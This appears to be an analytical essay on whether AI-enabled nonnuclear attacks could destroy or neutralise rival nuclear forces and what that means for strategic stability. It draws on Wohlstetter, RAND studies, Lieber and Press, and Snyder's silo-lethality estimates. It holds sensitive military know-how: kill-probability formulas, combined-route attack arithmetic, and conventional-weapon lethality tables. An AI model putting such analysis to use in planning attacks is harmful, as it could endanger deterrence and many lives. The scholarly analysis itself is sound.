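# AI-enabled nonnuclear attacks on an adversary's ability to retaliate, and their effects on strategic stability

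## Deterrence by retaliation and the meaning of strategic stability

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading a rival from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat only works if the country making it could still inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing a first strike, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability. The nuclear powers protect this capability by hiding their weapons, moving them or burying them in concrete, and for decades most analysts assumed that only another nuclear weapon could destroy them. Advanced AI has put that assumption in doubt. With better sensing, conventional missiles, cyberattack and missile defence, a state might stop a rival from retaliating, or limit the retaliation to a level it could bear, without using nuclear weapons.

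Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, that nuclear deterrence limits what even a technologically dominant state can force on its rivals. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on issues Russia would risk nuclear war over. If AI removed that limit, a state with a lead in AI could come close to dominating its rivals.

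### Why the number of warheads is not enough

In the late 1950s, most Western politicians and commentators thought that two nuclear arsenals more or less cancelled each other out. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, thought they were badly wrong. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) responded to the journalist Richard Rovere, who had argued that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that this assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He estimated that a bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack on it, even if each bomber had its own base and a shelter that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater.

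The argument grew out of a real weakness, which Michael Gerson describes in Colby and Gerson's essay collection *Strategic Stability* (2013). In 1953 the United States had 1,169 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union had 120, but this lead offered little safety because American plans sent the bombers forward in a crisis to crowded airfields in Europe. A study led by Wohlstetter calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 bombers there. Until it could protect the bombers, the Eisenhower administration planned to get them off the ground first if a Soviet attack looked imminent. A country that doubts its forces will survive has a reason to use them early, and many writers now fear AI could bring this pattern back.

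Buying more bombers would not have solved the problem. Wohlstetter estimated that one missile costing about $16 million could destroy a squadron costing half a billion dollars over five years. Even allowing for missiles that fail or miss, the squadron would cost about ten times as much as the missiles needed to destroy it.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear, and survival is only one of them. The force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, get a decision to retaliate made and communicated, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. The present debate about AI fits this list rather well, since conventional strikes affect survival, cyberattacks affect decision and communication, and missile defences affect penetration. Clearing one hurdle can also make another harder.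 Submarines and other mobile platforms are good at surviving, but Wohlstetter expected serious trouble in getting orders to them.

The weaker part of his case concerns the attacker's state of mind. He thought Soviet leaders might accept losses well below the more than 20 million dead of the Second World War if they thought not striking would be worse. He also thought uncertainty hurts an attacker less than a defender, because the attacker picks the moment. Whether any leader would feel that sure is still disputed. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the interview with 80,000 Hours, doubts that a president would simply believe an AI system that reported, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

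### The forces that carry retaliation

Nine states have nuclear weapons. They had a total of 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantling. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

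Intercontinental missiles in silos, which are hardened underground launch tubes, depend on strength and dispersal to survive an attack, because satellites can see where the silos are. According to the RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), growing missile accuracy undermined the safety of silos long ago and pushed the nuclear powers towards mobile forces. But silos remain in use. The US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields.

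A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile. It survives by moving and by hiding under netting or bridges or in tunnels. Russia and China rely heavily on mobile launchers. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles on their highways. Wohlstetter had foreseen the same objection to truck convoys in Europe.

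Ballistic missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles, survive by being hard to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, the oceans are vast and noisy, and the submarines are very quiet. Most analysts regard them as the nuclear force most likely to survive an attack. Britain has no other nuclear forces and keeps at least one of these submarines on patrol at all times, so its second-strike capability may at a given moment depend on a single vessel.

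Bombers are the most exposed while on the ground. They survive by dispersing or by taking off on warning, and unlike missiles, they can be called back. Keeping them permanently in the air is extremely expensive. In 1956 American bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month, about four per cent of the time, although many people believed that a third of the force was always in the air.

The table gives each state's forces, with warhead numbers based on Kristensen and Korda. The American figure is derived from their estimate that the United States and Russia together hold 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads.

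| State | Stockpiled warheads, January 2026 (approx.) | Main nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | Silos, submarines, bombers |
| China | 620 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines; bombers in development |
| France | 290 | Submarines, aircraft with cruise missiles |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Submarines |
| India | 190 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, submarines |
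| Pakistan | 170 | Land-based missiles, aircraft; sea-based weapons in testing |
| Israel | 90 | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| North Korea | 60 | Land-based missiles |

Such counts can mislead in the way Wohlstetter warned about. China keeps the vast majority of its warheads in storage, apart from their launchers, and may have had no more than 34 deployed in January 2026. To retaliate with the stored warheads, China would need them and their launchers to survive an attack, and would then have to bring the two together.

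These forces cannot retaliate without an order to fire. The people and systems that warn of an attack, decide how to respond, and transmit launch orders are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They include early-warning satellites and radars, the leader and advisers, and the radio links to submarines at sea. An attacker who could disable NC3 might be able to prevent retaliation without finding the weapons.

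NC3 also determines how long a country can wait before retaliating. Launch on warning means retaliating when sensors indicate an attack, before warheads arrive. Ride-out means absorbing an attack before deciding how to respond. A state whose silos would not survive an attack has reason to launch on warning, but it must then rely on its sensors and make a judgement within minutes. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in the *Introduction* to a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, trace the American launch-on-warning posture to its fixed land-based missiles, and suggest that a force of submarines and aircraft alone would let a president wait until warheads had verifiably hit. They call this "launch under attack", but Geist and Lohn use that phrase for firing while the attack is still under way.

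### What stability means

In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume, Thomas Schelling, the economist who did much to shape the theory, traces the vocabulary of stability to elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers from a disturbance and an unstable one falls apart. He explains that "delicate", in Wohlstetter's title, was another word for unstable. Schelling also recalls some senators asking Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, why he was pleased that the Soviets were building forces that could survive an American attack. McNamara answered that the Soviets would only think of attacking if they believed themselves vulnerable, which implies that each side is safer when the other's weapons can survive an attack.

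Four terms recur in the literature:

- Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for weapons that would let them do so.
- Crisis stability is the absence, during a crisis, of pressure to strike first for fear that the other side is about to.
- First-strike stability is the part of crisis stability that depends on forces: how much better going first is than going second.
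- Arms-race stability is the absence of strong incentives to build up; Geist and Lohn tie it to there being no gap in capabilities that either side could exploit.

In a hypothetical example of first-strike stability, two rivals each have 100 missiles, all in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys 50 silos and has nothing left against the other 50 missiles, so striking first is foolish. If each missile carries ten warheads, 20 missiles can destroy all 100 silos, leaving the attacker 80 in reserve. Each side then has a strong reason to fire first, even though neither has added a missile. This is why many analysts consider missiles with multiple warheads so destabilising. The calculation no longer holds if forces are hidden or moving, because the attacker does not know where to aim, but better sensing might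 remove that protection.

There is no agreement beyond that core, and Gerson observes that strategic stability has never had a single accepted definition or agreed measure. In 1955, a US government panel used "instability" to describe a future period in which each superpower could destroy the other no matter who struck first, and it urged the country to delay entering that period for as long as possible. Later strategists regarded the same condition as the hallmark of stability.

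Current definitions of strategic stability differ mostly in breadth. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, starts from a narrow one, under which two sides that want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis, and any war that does occur is deliberate. Geist and Lohn use a wider one, which asks whether adversaries have a significant incentive to engage in provocative behaviour of any kind. The choice of definition affects which weapons are considered destabilising. Geist and Lohn write that the United States wants to be able to track the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power, while Russia and China fear that the same technology could mature into a threat to them. Under the narrow definition, the programme is destabilising once it gives a state a reason to strike first, but under the wide definition it is already destabilising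 when Russia and China build weapons in response.

The different kinds of stability can also conflict. Geist and Lohn point out that a threat of massive, automatic retaliation is the best protection against a surprise attack in peacetime but very dangerous in a crisis, when forces are moving and mistakes are likely.

### Where AI comes in

The concern here is AI directed at a rival's ability to retaliate. A state could frighten its rival this way even if it kept every launch decision in human hands, as Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that they should. Much writing on AI and nuclear weapons is instead about whether a country should let AI into its own chain of command, to read warning data, advise leaders or even launch. Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit that problem in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. AI's role in the chain of command is probably modest for now, and Kristensen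 and Korda assume that it mainly does support work such as predictive maintenance and training simulation.

Lalwani distinguishes three ways of undermining a second-strike capability. A state could destroy its rival's whole arsenal in a "splendid first strike", disable the rival's NC3, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launched. The question is whether AI could make any of these methods, alone or in combination, work by nonnuclear means, and how rivals would respond if they believed it could.

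Geist and Lohn set out an early and influential version of this worry. In May and June 2017 they held three workshops with nuclear-security and AI experts, looking ahead to 2040. In outline, they argued that retaliation depends on forces that survive by moving and hiding. AI could make these forces easier to find, and conventional weapons more dangerous to silos, by improving the analysis of surveillance data, target recognition and the final guidance of weapons. A threat to use conventional weapons is much easier to believe than a nuclear one, so a country with these capabilities could press it in a crisis. Its adversary might then give in, fire before losing its weapons, or retaliate after an attack that failed to disarm it.

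Geist and Lohn argue that the technology can have these effects even if it doesn't work, as long as the rival thinks it might. They suggest that a nearly effective capability could be more dangerous than a finished one. Their example is Russia, which seems to have reinvested in large silo-based missiles because it feared for its mobile ones. Russia would have to launch the silo-based missiles during an attack. This explanation of Russia's motives is an inference, though a plausible one.

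The experts split on the technical question. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could enable a state to track and target retaliatory forces. Another, which included a prominent machine-learning researcher, answered that most learning systems are inherently open to deception, so the side being tracked could always fool them. These were informed opinions that nobody tested. Geist and Lohn also gave little attention to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, reasoning that it would save or destroy humanity and make nuclear strategy irrelevant. Lalwani, by contrast, singles out very fast AI progress as the case that could change the calculation.

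By 2026 the worry had broadened. Trinkunas and Lin consider AI-enabled surveillance combined with swarms of stealthy autonomous vehicles and very fast munitions, along with cyberattacks that could cut nuclear forces off from their commanders. They add that an attacker might expect the victim of a nonnuclear strike to hesitate to answer with nuclear weapons, even after losing much of its nuclear force. If attackers reason this way, they may be tempted to strike even when their capability is far from complete. But the same technologies may end up favouring the defender, they acknowledge, who can feed false data to an adversary's sensors and corrupt the data used to train its AI.

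Horowitz, writing in the same roundtable, is more doubtful that AI surveillance will put submarines and mobile launchers at serious risk, since hitting a launcher takes much more than finding it. But he argues that the less confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to accept dangerous uses of AI in its own nuclear forces. If he is right, a surveillance programme that could never disarm a rival might still frighten it into automating its warning and launch systems.

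## What counts as a retaliation-limiting attack

Strategists have several names for an attack on a rival's ability to retaliate, and writers on AI often switch between them without saying so. The broadest useful category is the retaliation-limiting attack, an attack by any means that is meant to prevent or severely reduce the victim's retaliation. Conventional missile strikes on silos would count, and so would a cyberattack that kept launch orders from reaching submarines. Surveillance would not count, even if it frightened the rival, unless someone used the data in such an attack.

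### The first-strike concepts

The most ambitious retaliation-limiting attack is the splendid first strike, which destroys all or nearly all of an adversary's ability to retaliate. The phrase is usually attributed to Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND and later at the Hudson Institute. Damage limitation is the lesser aim of reducing, but not eliminating, the harm that the adversary's nuclear weapons can do. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, similarly distinguish totally disarming attacks from mostly disarming ones, after which the attacker must block or absorb the remaining retaliation.

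A strike that destroys "nearly all" of a rival's missiles can still leave many warheads. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani for 80,000 Hours, imagined a rival with 300 missiles, 295 of which the attacker could destroy. That is 98 per cent of the missiles, but if each of the other five carried ten warheads, fifty could still arrive. A better test is whether the victim still has a second-strike capability. On this test, whether the same strike is splendid or merely damage-limiting might depend on how much loss the attacker will tolerate.

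Damage limitation also includes measures that are not attacks, such as fallout shelters. Missile defence is harder to classify. A state may build interceptors only to limit damage, with no intention of striking first. But its rival cannot be sure of that, and the same interceptors would work much better against the few missiles left after a first strike than against a full salvo. The rival therefore has reason to count them as part of a possible attack.

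Decapitation means attacking the adversary's leaders and its NC3. The University of Illinois' *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions*, a teaching glossary, includes a rival's command structure among counterforce targets. It is more useful to separate decapitation from counterforce, because decapitation leaves the weapons intact. A cyberattack might delay launch orders for three hours, until the victim's technicians repair the damage. Such an attack kills no leaders and destroys no weapons, and by itself it only delays retaliation. But if the attacker uses those three hours to destroy launchers, the cyberattack is part of a disarming strike. Winter-Levy thinks of cyber operations in roughly this way, as a means of gaining time.

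Even a lasting decapitation may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack destroyed the national command.

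The last distinction is between preemptive attacks, launched because the other side seems about to attack, and preventive attacks, launched because the attacker expects the balance to worsen. *Striking First*, a RAND study from the years after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, groups both under "anticipatory attack". It cites Israel's decision to strike in 1967 as a relatively easy one, because the threat looked certain and striking first looked highly advantageous. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor was preventive, because no Iraqi attack was imminent but Israel was about to lose its chance to stop the nuclear programme. The difference matters in law because the traditional standard permits striking first only with certain or nearly certain knowledge of an imminent attack.

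The line between preemptive and preventive attacks blurs when a rival sends its mobile launchers out of their garrisons during a crisis. An attack on the launchers is preemptive if they are preparing to fire, but preventive if they are only going into hiding and the attack comes before they disappear, even though the balance will worsen within hours and not years. The two movements may look identical from a satellite. *Striking First* makes the general point that visible preparations seldom reveal intentions, and that telling an attack from a defensive measure usually takes closely held information from human sources or intercepted communications. "Preventive" can also describe an attack on a rival's AI projects, but those are a different kind of target from its nuclear forces.

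### Three routes, and how they combine

Lalwani's three routes are to destroy the weapons, disable NC3 or intercept what is launched, and each has a different standard of success. To destroy the weapons, an attacker has to find every hidden launcher and submarine and hit them all at nearly the same time. Disabling NC3 requires no search for weapons, but the effect has to last, because a submarine commander who receives the order a day late can still fire. Missile defence requires no search either, but it has to deal with everything the victim launches, including decoys.

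An attacker could combine all three. Suppose the victim has N warheads. The attacker destroys a fraction d of them, keeps orders from reaching a fraction c of the survivors, and intercepts a fraction i of those launched. The number that arrive is

N × (1 − d) × (1 − c) × (1 − i).

If an attacker destroys 90 per cent of a 300-warhead arsenal, 30 warheads remain. If a third of those never receive a launch order, 20 are launched, and a defence that stops half of them lets 10 through. Although none of the three efforts is close to perfect, together they stop about 97 per cent of the arsenal. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, makes a similar argument. Its author doubts that a strike on the weapons or on NC3 could succeed alone, but thinks a state with a large technological lead might destroy enough for defences to "mop up" the rest.

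The multiplication can overstate the attacker's success because it takes each fraction as given. An early cyberattack could alert the victim, who might then launch before the strikes on the weapons began, and d would fall sharply. One route can also make another more effective, as when a delay in the victim's orders gives the attacker longer to search. It is hard to say in general which effect would dominate.

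An attack can also limit retaliation by leaving the victim able to retaliate but unwilling. Long and Green include this in their account of counterforce. Kahn described one form in 1965, in a scheme reproduced in the Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*. In a "constrained disarming attack", the attacker destroys much of the victim's force, spares the cities, and holds back enough weapons to destroy them later. The victim's leaders might then decide that a ragged counterstrike would only bring on the destruction of their cities. A retaliation-limiting attack can also be slow. Kahn imagined a "slow-motion counterforce war", in which each side spent weeks or months hunting the other's submarines and hidden missiles.

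### Wholly nonnuclear and mixed attacks

Many published arguments about AI and disarming strikes are about nuclear strikes. According to Winter-Levy, in most unclassified modelling the attacker finds the launchers and then bombards the area with nuclear warheads. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, defines the danger as a superpower using nuclear weapons to cripple its enemy's nuclear arsenal. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* assumes that an attacker would have to use warheads across large areas of ocean to be confident of destroying submarines, and notes that China, with its smaller arsenal, would have few warheads to spare for this.

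In a mixed attack, nonnuclear means such as sensing, cyberattack and missile defence support a nuclear strike. A wholly nonnuclear attack involves no nuclear weapons at any stage.

| Route | Wholly nonnuclear attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the weapons | Sensors guide conventional weapons to each target | Sensors narrow the search, and nuclear warheads cover the area that remains |
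| Disable NC3 | Cyberattack, jamming or conventional strikes | The same means, alongside nuclear strikes |
| Intercept what is launched | Interceptors face the survivors of a conventional strike | Interceptors face the survivors of a nuclear strike |

The distinction matters most for the first route. Long and Green observe that uncertainty about a target's location matters much less to an attacker with fast nuclear missiles than to one with slower aircraft and conventional bombs. They describe satellites that could locate a radio transmitter only to within an area several kilometres across. That might be precise enough for a nuclear barrage but would be nearly useless for aiming a conventional warhead. AI that shrank a search area a hundredfold could therefore greatly improve a mixed attack and still not give a wholly nonnuclear one the precision it needs.

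Evidence about one kind of attack therefore does not always apply to the other. If a study shows that launchers could survive a well-aimed nuclear barrage, they could presumably survive conventional missiles aimed with the same information. But a study showing that the nuclear barrage would succeed does not establish whether the conventional missiles would. Cyberattack is the exception, because a network intrusion works equally well whatever warheads follow it.

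*Striking First* contains one of the few direct judgements on a wholly nonnuclear attack. It concludes that a conventional first strike could not be expected to disarm North Korea effectively, let alone China. The assessment is brief and predates both modern AI and most of North Korea's present arsenal.

A state might attack with only conventional weapons while warning that it would answer any nuclear reply with annihilation. The attack counts as nonnuclear because no nuclear weapon is detonated, but its success would depend partly on a nuclear threat, as in Kahn's constrained disarming attack. Nearly every realistic case has this feature, because the states most likely to acquire such a capability already have nuclear weapons.

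### The arithmetic of survivors

Suppose an attacker strikes n targets and destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is pⁿ, and the average number of survivors is n(1 − p).

| Targets | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all | Average number surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 100 launchers | 0.95 | 0.006 | 5 |
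| 100 launchers | 0.99 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 100 launchers | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all hundred launchers, the attacker can miss only about one target in a thousand. If the victim has both the ten submarines and the hundred launchers, and p is 0.95 for each submarine and 0.99 for each launcher, the attacker's chance of destroying them all is 0.60 × 0.37, or about 22 per cent.

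The attacker must find the target, track it until the weapon arrives, and then destroy it, so p is the product of the probabilities of success at each step. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, p is about 0.97, and the chance of destroying all hundred launchers falls to about 5 per cent.

An average of half a surviving submarine can also hide a large risk to the attacker. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. At that loading, the attacker has a 40 per cent chance of facing at least 200 warheads, or however many of them the surviving crew could launch.

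These figures all assume that failures are independent, but real failures would often have a common cause. Suppose that, in the example of a hundred launchers with p at 0.99, the AI system that identifies launchers works perfectly in 98 cases out of 100, and the attacker destroys every one. In the other two cases, the rival has found a disguise that fools the system, and fifty launchers survive. An average of one launcher still survives, but the chance of complete success is now 98 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if failures are independent. The attacker also has a one-in-fifty chance of facing half the force. With independent failures, the chance of even six launchers surviving was below one in a thousand.

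A shared error can therefore make a disarming strike look more promising and also make its failure far worse. It also limits how much better weapons can help. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the whole targeting picture is wrong, better missiles can't raise the chance of complete success above 90 per cent. Firing twice at each target helps when a missile malfunctions, but not when both missiles are heading for the same decoy. The attacker also can't easily measure the risk beforehand, because nobody can rehearse the full attack on the real target.

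Deception is one source of shared error. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may make military deception more effective, and so increase uncertainty in war rather than reduce it. Another source is secrets that the other side discovers. Long and Green relay an account that American signals intelligence once found a flaw that would have let the United States block Moscow's orders to its missile forces, submarines and aircraft. The Soviets apparently fixed the flaw at some point, after which any plan that still relied on it would have failed against all three forces at once.

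### How much retaliation deters

Strategists have never agreed on how many surviving warheads it takes to deter an attack. Kahn (1963), in *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate*, recorded suggestions that two protected missiles might be enough for the United States, one able to reach Moscow and the other Leningrad. Advocates of this "minimum deterrence" more commonly asked for 50 to 100. Those who wanted an assured capacity to devastate Soviet cities named figures between 10 and 1,000. American planners in the 1960s defined the requirement by the damage it would inflict, which at one point meant killing roughly a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying roughly half of Soviet industry.

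Winter-Levy describes two schools in the current debate. The first, dominant among academics, holds that the relative size of the surviving forces hardly matters. Even if the United States could destroy 90 per cent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons, the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States, so pursuing the capability is pointless and dangerous. The second, which has long influenced American policy, favours damage limitation. Its supporters see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They add that American threats to escalate become more credible if an adversary believes the United States could limit the damage.

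The two schools partly answer different questions. *Striking First* argues that the less certain an enemy attack is, the less weight a leader should give to the advantage of going first. Suppose a leader expects to lose A cities after striking first and B cities if the enemy strikes first, and q is the chance that the enemy will strike. Counting only cities, going first looks better once q exceeds A/B. If B is 20, that threshold is 10 per cent when A is 2 and 50 per cent when A is 10.

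In peacetime, when q is tiny, even two surviving warheads may be enough to deter. They may not be enough in a crisis that seems to be heading for war, and there the damage-limitation school has the stronger argument about what leaders would care about. But its opponents find the capability dangerous because, by the same calculation, every improvement in A lowers the level of fear at which striking first seems sensible. The calculation also leaves out moral and political consequences, and assumes that the leader trusts the estimate of A. *Striking First* itself sets a strict standard for preventive attack on a nuclear-armed state: except in the most desperate circumstances, the attacker would probably need to be able to destroy all of the weapons.

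Tolerance for loss may vary as much as estimates of loss. In a comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a reader argues that an AI whose infrastructure was dispersed and backed up might accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side. The essay's author replies that the same logic applies to states, since an authoritarian government might accept sacrifices that a democratic one would not. This is speculative, but it shows why no fixed number of warheads can guarantee deterrence. Winter-Levy seems right that "unacceptable damage" is a political question and very hard to settle in advance.

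### Two tests from the Cold War

In 1964, Glenn Kent, then an air force brigadier general in the Pentagon's research directorate, led a US study of what serious damage limitation would cost. He describes it in *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir that RAND published in 2008. His team considered five ways to protect the population: fallout shelters, missile defence, strikes on Soviet nuclear forces, anti-submarine warfare and defence against bombers. They divided the money so that an extra dollar spent on any of the five would save the same number of people. They also assumed that the Soviet Union would adapt its attack to whatever the United States built, because assuming a fixed attack would have overstated the value of the defences.

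The United States would have had to spend $28 billion for 70 per cent of Americans to survive a given Soviet attack. The Soviets could have responded by adding weapons, so the cost-exchange ratio also mattered. This is what one side must spend to neutralise a weapon, divided by what the other side spends to add it. The published study put the ratio at 0.8 for 70 per cent survival and 1.7 for 90 per cent. Kent's team then realised that the official exchange rate for the rouble had distorted the comparison. If Soviet missiles cost about as much as American ones, the ratios were about 2 and 6.

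After seeing the revised figures, Defence Secretary McNamara concluded that the United States would probably not win this race. He added that critics would say 70 per cent survival meant more than 60 million dead. He preferred to seek a treaty limiting nationwide defences, and that year's draft presidential memorandum did not list damage limitation as a strategic objective.

Kahn had illustrated the same problem a year earlier with hypothetical forces for the 1970s. If the United States struck first with a modest force, the Soviets could still kill between 100 and 200 million people. A larger American force, with shelters and some missile defence, might cut that to fewer than 20 million. But if the Soviets responded by deploying 5,000 heavy, well-protected missiles, the toll could return to between 100 and 200 million. Kahn warned that these illustrative figures were misleadingly simple.

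Both exercises concerned mixed attacks on a superpower, so they cannot show whether a nonnuclear attack on a small arsenal would work. Kent's method is more applicable here than his numbers. Any claim that AI makes damage limitation practical needs to be supported by a cost-exchange ratio that accounts for the rival's response. In Kent's study, that ratio worsened steeply as protection became nearly complete.

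The United States kept searching for Soviet weapons after McNamara's decision, and Long and Green argue that most scholars have badly underestimated how successful that search was. In the 1950s, American intelligence was finding targets by debriefing people who had returned from the Soviet Union, eventually more than 300,000 of them. RAND analysts at the time widely assumed that the United States could not even locate Soviet air bases.

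The evidence on submarines is strong. To reach the Atlantic, Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where a network of underwater microphones could detect them from hundreds of miles away. American submarines then followed them, sometimes for an entire patrol, and collided with them at least three times in 1970 alone. The American advantage shrank in the 1970s, when longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay in defended waters near home. Even so, Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, said he had been confident that the Navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarine force at very short notice.

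The case is much thinner for mobile missiles. In 1985 the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to threaten them. According to a declassified history, the standard was the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. The programme's results are still largely secret. Long and Green show that Washington took the task seriously, but they infer some success from fragments, including a Russian officer's account that relies on Western press reports. Against a hundred launchers, the official standard would have left 25 to 50 intact, which would count as damage limitation but fall far short of a splendid first strike.

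Long and Green take no position on whether an American strike would have worked at any point. Winter-Levy, who cites their work, says the advantage at sea never extended to a splendid first strike. But Long and Green's evidence does show that a force can keep its reputation for being impossible to find after an adversary has learned to find it, and that outsiders may not learn of the change for decades.

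Long and Green also try to rebut a famous counterexample, the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a single confirmed kill. They call the comparison misleading because American intelligence had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, the Scud crews communicated by landline and courier, and the launchers were much smaller than those that carry intercontinental missiles. They add that pilots had less reason to take risks because the Scuds did not threaten the American homeland, and that the United States was not using nuclear-armed missiles, which could have made up for uncertainty about where the launchers were. This last point is a fair defense of a mixed attack, but a wholly nonnuclear attacker would face the same handicap as the pilots in Iraq.

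## Destroying nuclear forces with conventional weapons

Conventional counterforce means attacking an adversary's nuclear forces with nonnuclear explosive weapons, such as cruise missiles, guided bombs and drones. Strategists have usually assumed that these weapons are too weak to destroy a missile in its silo and too slow to hit one before it is launched. Better guidance has largely made up for their limited explosive power, at least in theory, but it has done much less to make up for their lack of speed.

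### Accuracy in place of explosive yield

The best-known account of the change is *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), in which the American political scientists Lieber and Press argued that technology was eroding states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. They argued that the United States should therefore improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid cutting its arsenal.

Lieber and Press's main figures are for nuclear warheads. *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018), a shorter version of their argument, estimates that in 1985 the largest warhead on the best American land-based missile had a 54 per cent chance of destroying a Soviet silo, and a submarine-launched warhead had less than a 10 per cent chance. By 2018 the chances had risen to about 75 and 80 per cent. In their model, two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos would have left 42 silos intact in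 1985 and none in 2018. Accuracy alone does not explain the last result, since two shots at 80 per cent would still leave about eight. Presumably the model also lets the attacker replace missiles that malfunction, which Lieber and Press say American forces have the technical means to do within minutes. Their 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the submarine warhead's chance at about 90 per cent, so all these numbers are best treated as rough.

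The standard calculation shows why accuracy matters so much. A weapon's lethal radius (LR) is the greatest distance at which its explosion still destroys the target. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half of all shots land. The chance that one shot destroys the target is

1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²).

The chance of destroying the target is 50 per cent if the lethal radius equals the CEP, and 94 per cent if the lethal radius is twice the CEP. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the explosive yield, so halving the CEP raises the chance as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

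A cruise missile with a CEP of 3 metres is thirty times more accurate than a 90-kiloton submarine warhead with a CEP of 90 metres. By this rule, the extra accuracy is equivalent to a 27,000-fold increase in yield, so a little over three tonnes of TNT, which is within the range of conventional bombs, could have the same effect as 90,000 tonnes. The rule is unreliable so close to an explosion, so this calculation shows only that the idea of destroying nuclear forces with conventional weapons isn't absurd.

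Several scientists thought Lieber and Press had claimed too much. Alvin Saperstein, a physicist at Wayne State University, objected that nothing described in their article could threaten missile submarines. In a letter printed with his, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT accepted that silos had become more vulnerable but thought this mattered little, because only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in them. China has since built three silo fields, so this argument is weaker than it was in 2018. Carr and MacDonald also found no support for the statement that conventional weapons could destroy most types of nuclear target. That complaint was fair, and no one published a proper calculation for another six years.

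### Conventional missiles against silos

A nuclear explosion usually destroys a missile in its silo by shaking it. The blast pushes on the ground, the silo moves with it, and the missile breaks against the cage that holds it. How much shaking the missile can take depends on its shock absorbers, whose details are not public. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, therefore used published data on ground motion to calculate how close to a silo a buried conventional charge would have to explode to shake it as badly as a nuclear blast just strong enough to destroy the missile. That distance plus the radius of the silo gives the lethal radius for the formula above.

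Snyder applied the method to two American cruise missiles: the ship- and submarine-launched Tomahawk and the smaller, air-launched JASSM. The US government says its precision weapons have a CEP of less than 3 metres. The table shows the chance that one missile destroys a silo, first with a CEP of 3 metres and then with every uncertain assumption chosen to disfavour the attacker, including a CEP of 4 metres. The table also includes two American nuclear warheads for comparison.

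| Weapon | Russian or Chinese silo | Same, worst assumptions | American silo | Same, worst assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | 99.8% | 80% | 97.6% | 59% |
| JASSM | 92.1% | 59% | 74.1% | 35% |
| Minuteman III warhead (300 kilotons) | 96% | – | 92% | – |
| Trident warhead (90 kilotons) | 89% | – | 84% | – |

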